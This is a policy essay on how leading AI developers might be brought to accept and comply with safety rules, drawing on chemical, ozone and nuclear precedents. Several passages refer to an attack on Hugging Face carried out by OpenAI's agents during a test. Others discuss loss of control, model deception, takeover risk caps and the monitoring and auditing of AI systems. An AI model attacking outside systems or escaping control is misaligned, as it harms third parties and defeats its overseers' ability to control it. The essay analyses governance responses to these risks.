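Chemical companies also shared a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a new code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution to emergency planning, but each company set its own targets. Companies also graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described this approach as persuasion without enforcement.

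King and Lenox, whose study appeared in 2000, tested whether the code made members cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the EPA. The study had four main steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.
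3. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved each year, allowing for size, starting level of pollution and other differences.

They found no evidence that members improved faster. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. In a stricter version, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That version depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence about the rest. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the code.

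The study measured only toxic emissions, so members may have improved in other ways, such as preparing for accidents. They may also have reported their emissions more honestly. But the study does show that the public could learn little from a company's membership about whether it was reducing pollution faster than others.

### Why a code without sanctions attracts poor performers

Suppose outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones. Membership is worth 5 to a dirty company, which has a lot to hide, but only 1 to a clean company that people already trust. If the paperwork costs 2, the dirty company joins and the clean one stays out. Economists call this adverse selection. Members may also make less effort because membership protects them from criticism, which is called moral hazard.

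Inspections and expulsion would change both decisions. If the dirty company had to spend another 6 on cleaning up, membership would cost it 8 and be worth 5, so it would stay out. Membership would then be a better sign of quality. If that raised its value to the clean company from 1 to 3, the clean company would join.

King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than comparable non-members, which fits the theory. However, the first participants already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so they hadn't joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also didn't find that especially dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Their data are better evidence that the code failed to improve its members than that it attracted dirty ones.

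The chemical industry later made Responsible Care stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says successful programs usually have outside pressure and impartial checks. The White House Accord requires an external auditor, so it has stronger impartial checks than Responsible Care had at first. But like Responsible Care, it lists procedures and leaves the results to each company, and it sets no penalty for failure.

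### Two ways to profit from a rule

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the first motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A large company can gain from a rule that raises every company's costs if it raises smaller competitors' costs more. Roughly, the large company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose it sells 100 units at a price of 10 and a cost of 6 each, for a profit of 400. A rule adds 1 to its unit cost and 3 to its competitors', so they produce less and the price rises. If the large company still sells 100 units, its profit rises to 500 at a price of 12 but falls to 350 at a price of 10.5. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol partly fits this theory, since small producers were the main losers.

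John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained the second motive in their 2000 paper *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Companies may restrain themselves just enough that nobody bothers to campaign for a stricter law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to its supporters and cost them 4 to get passed. If companies voluntarily deliver 6, the law would add only 4 more, so its supporters would gain nothing by campaigning. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was therefore greater.

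Companies have to offer more in this bargain once people have organized. If campaigners have already spent their 4, companies have to offer nearly 10 to stop them. AI developers may be in this position after the attack on Hugging Face and the November elections, so voluntary promises that would have satisfied critics in 2023 may not be enough now. OpenAI's June proposal goes beyond a voluntary promise but could have a similar effect, since a mild federal law would replace state laws.

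### Do AI safety rules entrench the leaders?

Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of the first motive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory testing and complex compliance rules, not a ten-person start-up. It adds that limits on open models would push customers toward companies like Anthropic. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with the railroads' campaign for published rates, which made it easier for a cartel to catch members who secretly cut prices. It also suggests that pacing would let unprofitable companies spend less without fear of being overtaken.

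The critics have a good point about fixed costs. Suppose a round of mandatory testing costs $20 million. Anthropic takes in that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate, but a company with $100 million in annual sales would have to spend a fifth of its revenue. Open-weight developers also can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring them to be able to recall models would effectively ban open weights.

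But the critics rely mostly on motive and historical analogy. Neither article estimates what the proposed rules would cost a small developer or names one that such rules have driven out of the market. The spending argument is also weaker for Anthropic than it looks, because most of its computing bills would continue during a pause.

The best reply is that the rules needn't apply to small companies. Amodei's proposed legislation and most duties in California's SB 53 already exempt them. Amodei's plan would cover a ten-person start-up only if it built a frontier model, and its size would then be a poor reason to skip the tests. But an exemption doesn't help a well-funded challenger about to reach the frontier, which is the competitor a leader has most reason to fear.

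A limit on pace benefits the leader if every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, because the ranking stays the same. But if developers have to stop at a fixed capability threshold until they can show that their models are safe, the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. Amodei's capability thresholds work this way, so Anthropic could lose its lead under them, but he hasn't said where they should be set.

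A rule can benefit its sponsor and still protect the public. The American Conservative mentions "bootleggers and Baptists," the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for the two groups that gained when American states banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists who wanted less drinking and bootleggers who wanted the legal shops closed. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's alliance with environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy," and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. A sponsor's self-interest is a reason to examine a rule's details, but not enough reason to reject it.

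| What to check | Suggests a self-serving rule | Suggests a costly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays most | Small developers, through a high fixed cost | The developers with the most capable models |
| Which models it would stop | Those of challengers or open-weight developers | The sponsor's own last model or its next one |
| When the sponsor complies | Only when its competitors must | Earlier, and at a disadvantage |
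| Help for small developers | The sponsor opposes exemptions and free testing | The sponsor supports them |
| Stricter laws | The rule replaces them | The rule leaves them in force |

By these tests, Anthropic's proposals appear to hurt its interests more than they serve them. The company has already delayed its own model, and its proposed speed limit would slow its own research. But its shares rose when it announced the delay, so it is somewhat unclear how much it expects to lose. OpenAI's June proposal does worse because it would replace state laws, though the company conceded something to competitors in November by publishing its perplexity figures.

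Companies that oppose the rules have interests too. Meta refused to sign the European Code, and a developer trying to catch up has little reason to welcome new duties. Nvidia's chief executive rejected Amodei's plan, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

### Which conditions for success exist in AI?

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After an attack by OpenAI's agents, nonprofits sued five companies, much as the public blamed the whole chemical industry for Bhopal. But Anthropic can win customers from OpenAI after an accident, whereas a nuclear utility could seldom win customers from another utility. An AI company may therefore gain something from a competitor's accident, even as it fears the regulation that could follow.

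No American regulator can yet frighten a leading developer as the NRC could frighten a utility. The European Commission comes closer, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. Fear of future laws can also lead companies to accept limits, as DuPont's decision in 1986 suggests, but only while they think the laws are likely. Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes federal limits less likely for now.

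Insurers have much less influence over AI companies than over nuclear utilities. No American law makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. Anthropic has enough cash to pay most claims itself, so threatening to cancel its policy would give an insurer little power over it. A smaller developer might need the insurance more.

AI also lacks a common technical standard. Developers have no agreed unit for capability or safety, and OpenAI's perplexity proposal hasn't yet led to one. Governments could set the Montreal Protocol's limits as percentage cuts in production because a ton of a given CFC is the same chemical whoever makes it, and the industry already collected production figures. INPO's inspectors could compare nuclear plants that used a few similar types of reactor.

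## Which arrangements could make a leading developer accept and comply?

Regulators and insurers have much less power over leading AI developers than over nuclear utilities, so an agreement would itself have to put some pressure on developers. A leading developer will weigh what it gains by joining against what it gives up, while its rivals will care more about who checks its compliance, what happens after a breach and what it would lose by leaving.

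### What would change the leader's answer?

In the repeated game, the leader earned 3 a round if everyone kept the rule, 5 if it alone broke it and 2.5 once everyone had dropped it. It kept the rule only if its discount factor was at least 0.80. A company would have a discount factor of 0.7 if it discounted profits at 10% a year and saw about a 28% chance each quarter that the race would end. That company would break the rule even if its rivals would discover the breach within one round.

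An agreement can give members something worth 0.5 a round, which raises the payoff for complying to 3.5 and lowers the threshold to (5 − 3.5) / (5 − 2.5), or 0.60. It can also charge a company 1 for every round of breach, which cuts the payoff for cheating to 4 and lowers the threshold to (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 0.67. The leader complies in either case because its 0.7 is above both thresholds. But if discovery takes two rounds, the 0.7 must be squared, which gives 0.49. That is below both thresholds, so neither measure is enough alone.

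| Terms | Threshold | Discovery after one round (0.70) | Discovery after two rounds (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra terms | 0.80 | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Benefit of 0.5 | 0.60 | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.67 | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Both | 0.33 | Complies | Complies |

These numbers are invented and show only the direction of each effect. The table assumes that a cheating company gets no benefit in the rounds when it cheats. If it keeps receiving the benefit until its rivals find out, the threshold with both measures rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and with a two-round delay the leader breaks the rule. It also breaks the rule if it faces a single penalty of 1 on discovery instead of 1 for each round. An agreement should therefore provide benefits only after a clean inspection and make penalties grow with the length of the breach.

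### Promises that wait for rivals

A developer could sign a promise that takes effect only when named rivals sign the same one. For example, Anthropic might promise six weeks of outside testing for every new frontier model, starting on the day that OpenAI and Google promise it too. Anthropic would lose no time before then, and afterwards the two companies most likely to overtake it would also lose six weeks per model.

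This promise removes the fear of waiting alone, which is the main problem in an assurance game. It doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat later, so it would also have to specify an inspector and a penalty. The simplest penalty is to release every company from the promise if one breaks it. But then a company that leaves loses only its rivals' restraint, which a strong leader can often do without.

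Naming rivals also gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still hasn't taken effect. A developer that wanted to look cooperative could make its promise depend on a company it expects to refuse.

The agreement could instead take effect once its signatories account for a set share of the industry. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so no single small producer could hold it up. An AI version might start once the signatories control, for example, 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models, though a large company could still block it. The companies would also need legal advice, because matching conditional promises look a lot like an agreement between competitors.

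### Four ways to pause together

Under coordinated pausing, one developer's failed test stops work on similar models at all of them. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out four versions in 2023:

| Version | Who tests | Who checks the pause | After a breach | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
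| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | The auditor | Damages under the audit contract | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In every version, a leading developer would have to delay its launch, stop training and fine-tuning the failed model and similar ones, hold back related research papers, and restrict access to similar models already on sale. A company could lose revenue because a competitor's model failed a test. In return, its competitors would stop too, and its researchers would get time to study a model that is dangerous in practice, not just in theory.

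Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they consider the mutual auditor the most promising version for now. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and it could warn the other developers without their having to talk to each other. In 2023, only ARC Evals, now METR, seemed able to do the job. METR already has some of the necessary access to several developers, but none has agreed to stop when METR tells it to. Alaga and Schuett say developers might accept such an auditor only if they trust it, its tests are objective enough and their main competitors also take part.

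The companies could also use the scheme against each other. A leader about to lose first place might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a company in fourth place might trigger one to catch up. The second danger is greater if each company has its own auditor. Alaga and Schuett reply that open testing methods and whistleblower protection would make a false alarm risky, because several teams at the company would have to keep the secret. That is a reasonable answer to outright fraud, but it helps less when a test result is ambiguous and a company prefers the alarming interpretation. The contract should therefore also let the auditor repeat the test quickly before other companies have to pause.

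A developer could easily leave an arrangement based on contracts, because a court will usually make a company pay damages but won't force it to pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest penalties tied to revenue and large enough to deter developers from leaving. They also mention that cloud companies could require pauses in their terms of service and cut off a developer that ignored one, though competition law may prevent this if the cloud companies act together.

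The scheme also leaves open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and which models count as "similar," which are its two most disputed definitions. A pause doesn't stop every kind of progress, either. If developers can still experiment with small models, they may improve their methods for months and then make a sudden jump when the pause ends.

### A government power to block release

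In June 2026, months before he called for pacing, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to airplanes. It proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests found unacceptable risks.

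Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework to go with the essay, and its release power is weaker than the comparison with airplanes suggests. A government agency could act on only four grounds:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed," pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

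The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further model releases until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A dangerous model could already be on sale when the agency acts, whereas an aircraft regulator checks a new design before it carries passengers. The framework also lists the power to block under "possible approaches," not among its firm recommendations.

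*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a stricter release rule, under which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorize a potentially high-risk model. If they weren't satisfied, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield would also require a risk assessment before training starts, which might later become a requirement to get permission to train.

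Under either version, a leader gives up the final decision on its own product. In return, its domestic rivals face the same test, and it perhaps gains more freedom than it has now. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." That is hard to reconcile with the official account of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI told the government voluntarily, but informal pressure might not become public. If the claim is right, a law that required written grounds for blocking a release and gave developers a right of appeal could leave a developer better off than it is today.

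A government that can block models can also use that power to punish companies. The Pentagon has already penalized Anthropic over its restrictions on military use, and a government could delay a disfavored company's model for two months and let a rival release first. Anthropic offers several safeguards, under which the agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, treat equally capable models alike and act only on the four listed grounds, never on its own view of the risk. For imminent dangers, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse if the court didn't uphold it.

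These safeguards would do a lot to prevent favoritism, but they make the system depend heavily on the evaluators. If a qualified evaluator with good access is too lenient, the agency can't overrule it. Developers would therefore look for lenient evaluators. To counter this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones to companies at random. The policy group FAS would use federally funded research centers such as MITRE as assessors, since they already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government. These centers would depend less on AI companies for money but more on the government, which doesn't help prevent favoritism.

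Someone also has to build the testing capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's federal proposal for describing the replacement of state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Politics may be the harder obstacle, since a release gate would have to become law despite going further than what companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing company practice became law.

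### A cap on estimated risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the idea to whole companies:

1. Several outside organizations get employee-level access to each frontier company.
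2. Each one estimates the existential risk that the company's operations will create over a set period, such as the next month. This includes work on models the company hasn't released.
3. The government combines the estimates in a weighted average, with the same weights for every company.
4. Each company has to keep its figure below a cap that the government sets.

A leading developer gives up the freedom to take risks above the cap, even in private. But it can move as fast as it likes below the cap, which should appeal to a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. It could lower its risk figure by choosing a model design that lets people follow the model's reasoning, monitoring its agents more closely, or naming someone with the power to switch off a misbehaving model. None of these steps would let it move faster under a plain speed limit. As with the release gate, a company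 could leave the arrangement only by moving its work out of reach of American law.

The example cap limits each company to a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project derives it from the scenario that Gan also used, an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. It supposes that assessors would put the chance at about 40% if the cap were in place and the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months would produce a total risk of about 42%, close to that estimate. The Project admits that this is "enormously high." By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

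A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If the cap slows the companies so much that the period lasts 30 months, and they use their full allowance throughout, the total risk rises to about 60% by the same arithmetic. The government would have to limit the total as well, or lower the monthly cap as the period gets longer.

The estimates are the weakest part. There is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against, and METR's staff couldn't agree on how to interpret some of Anthropic's internal data. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, a hostile government could press for higher ones, and bias would be hard to prove because the estimates are ultimately judgments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these dangers, and also that assessors who look one month ahead may not reward research that takes three years to bring benefits.

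The Project's best argument for a risk cap is that rules that are easier to check slow companies down at the wrong time. One such rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. It would slow development mostly in the early stages, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety work. The Project therefore suggests starting with a simple rule and adding the risk cap once competent assessors exist. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in other safety-critical industries, so the cap has good precedents even if the risk estimates have none.

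Companies could also adopt a cap voluntarily. The Project thinks that risk estimates everyone trusted might let rivals slow down step by step, each responding to the others. But any one of them could restart the race by leaving the arrangement.

### Benefits that only members get

In the worked example, a modest benefit changed the leader's choice when rivals could spot a breach quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a benefit that Congress or a state could create. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort suits (private claims for harm) over what customers do with their models, if a private body certified that they met a higher standard of care. The government would authorize and oversee these private bodies.

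The protection could leave people harmed by a misused model without compensation from its developer, and it could make the developer less careful. Anthropic rejects this kind of exchange in its June framework, which says that compliance with a federal regime shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability under state law. Ball's defenders can answer that the protection covers only misuse by customers. OpenAI would have remained liable for the attack on Hugging Face, because its own agents carried it out during its own test. A certificate could also prevent more harm than the threat of a lawsuit does, if earning it requires more care than courts would.

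The benefit matters most to a company that fears lawsuits, and developers with large cash reserves may not fear ordinary ones. Insurance has the same limitation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post describes a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce safety standards much as the nuclear industry's insurer does. A rich developer could ignore such an insurer unless the law made the insurance compulsory.

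Public contracts would be easier to arrange, because the government could decide to buy AI only from members. But a developer with little government business would lose little by staying out. A government might also attach other conditions to its contracts, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. A fixed list of reasons for losing a contract would help prevent that.

Computing power is the benefit a leading developer could least do without. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so losing access would hurt it far more than a fine. The threat may be too severe to carry out, because cutting off a developer would also cut off its customers. A regulator could make it more believable by blocking only new chips at first, which would delay the next model but leave current services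 running.

### Checking internal use without revealing secrets

A rule that covers only release leaves a large gap, because a developer could comply fully and still pull ahead by using its best model, unreleased, to build the next one. Reporting rules can leave a similar gap. In Anthropic's June framework, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met either definition. Under the July text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, loss of control counts even without death or injury.

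Inspectors could start by checking how the computers are used. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed but anonymous usage reports, and describes how to check them by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating, so the developer's methods stay secret.

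Some rules can't be checked from computing records alone. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies might do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to read enough of a model's work to decide whether it counts as AI research. They would also need a definition of when training ends, which is hard to write if the developer keeps updating the model.

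Evaluators must also check that the model they tested is the one in use. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett noted that the version of GPT-4 that auditors examined differed from the one OpenAI released. A developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, and the developer's cloud provider could confirm that the running model matches it. But every update changes the fingerprint, and according to Ball, developers make small updates almost weekly. The rule would have to specify which updates need a new test.

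Closer inspection makes leaks more likely. Auditors could be limited to viewing sensitive material in secure rooms with no outside connection, but they rarely have as much to spend on security as a leading developer and may be an easier target for thieves. Anthropic would require auditors to protect what they see and to keep details such as model architecture, cost and size confidential. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems to help with audits, since a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

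Competitors don't need most of these secrets. OpenAI can decide whether to keep a rule by knowing whether Anthropic is complying, without knowing how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator could publish a monthly finding for each rule ("complies," "doesn't comply" or "couldn't determine") and keep the evidence confidential. This would shorten the detection lag if rivals trusted the evaluator and the company couldn't delay or edit the findings. The law should also guarantee the evaluator's access, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it just when an audit would restrict its training.

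### Thresholds that age and developers that grow

Most proposals decide which models to cover by the amount of computing power used in training. This is easy to measure before a model exists, but the capability that a given amount of computing power produces changes quickly. Ball expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. A fixed threshold would soon cover small companies whose models are well behind the frontier. Raising it to spare them could leave out models trained with less computing power that are just as dangerous as last year's best. Ball adds that thresholds set before reasoning models appeared would have missed some of them, because much of their improvement came from later stages of training.

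Rules could apply to companies instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a trigger such as a developer's total annual spending on AI research or computing. The rule would then cover all the company's activities, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by staff. Anthropic's framework combines both approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. A company that spent $900 million on research and had little revenue would be exempt even if it built the world's best model, so the law would also need a capability test.

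Smaller developers need some influence over the rules, or they will reasonably suspect that the leader wrote them for its own benefit. Giving developers a vote on each decision would be risky. If each had one vote on when a pause should end, the companies behind the leader could vote to prolong its pause, and if votes depended on size, the leader could block everyone else. It would be safer to give smaller companies free testing, a say in designing the tests and a right to challenge them at the yearly review, and to have an independent auditor apply the tests to everyone.

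The 70% rule for outside customers would also favor the leader, because it limits research to the same share of every company's computing power. A new company without many customers might have to leave most of its machines idle. A small developer could reasonably be exempt from the rule until it neared the frontier.

### Developers in other countries

A rule that covered only American companies would miss some of the least careful developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last even though Europe has the strictest AI law, which suggests that passing a strict law doesn't quickly make a company careful.

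A leading developer will worry most about China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, a domestic rule could delay American companies by about a year at most before they lost their lead. The estimate is a guess by people who support pacing, and Chinese developers might progress faster on their own than it assumes. But the government could monitor the lead and relax the rule if the lead shrank too fast, which would address the fear of China better than a fixed pause.

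Amodei would extend the rules through a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Belfield also proposes making access to chips depend on meeting standards, backed by inspections. An international AI agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. He argues that this is practical because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has six to 59 manufacturers.

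China may prefer making its own chips to accepting inspections in exchange for American ones, especially since Xi has already criticized Amodei's plan. Besides imposing restrictions, Belfield's agency would help its members use AI and share in the benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear power. That offer would appeal much more to countries with no chip industry than to China.

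The United States might have to start with a smaller arrangement with China. The think tank IFP recommends using the new dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Verification would have to be tougher than at home, since a government could tamper with chips in its own data centers or run secret data centers. Engineers could start developing and testing the verification equipment now, before either government has agreed to slow down.
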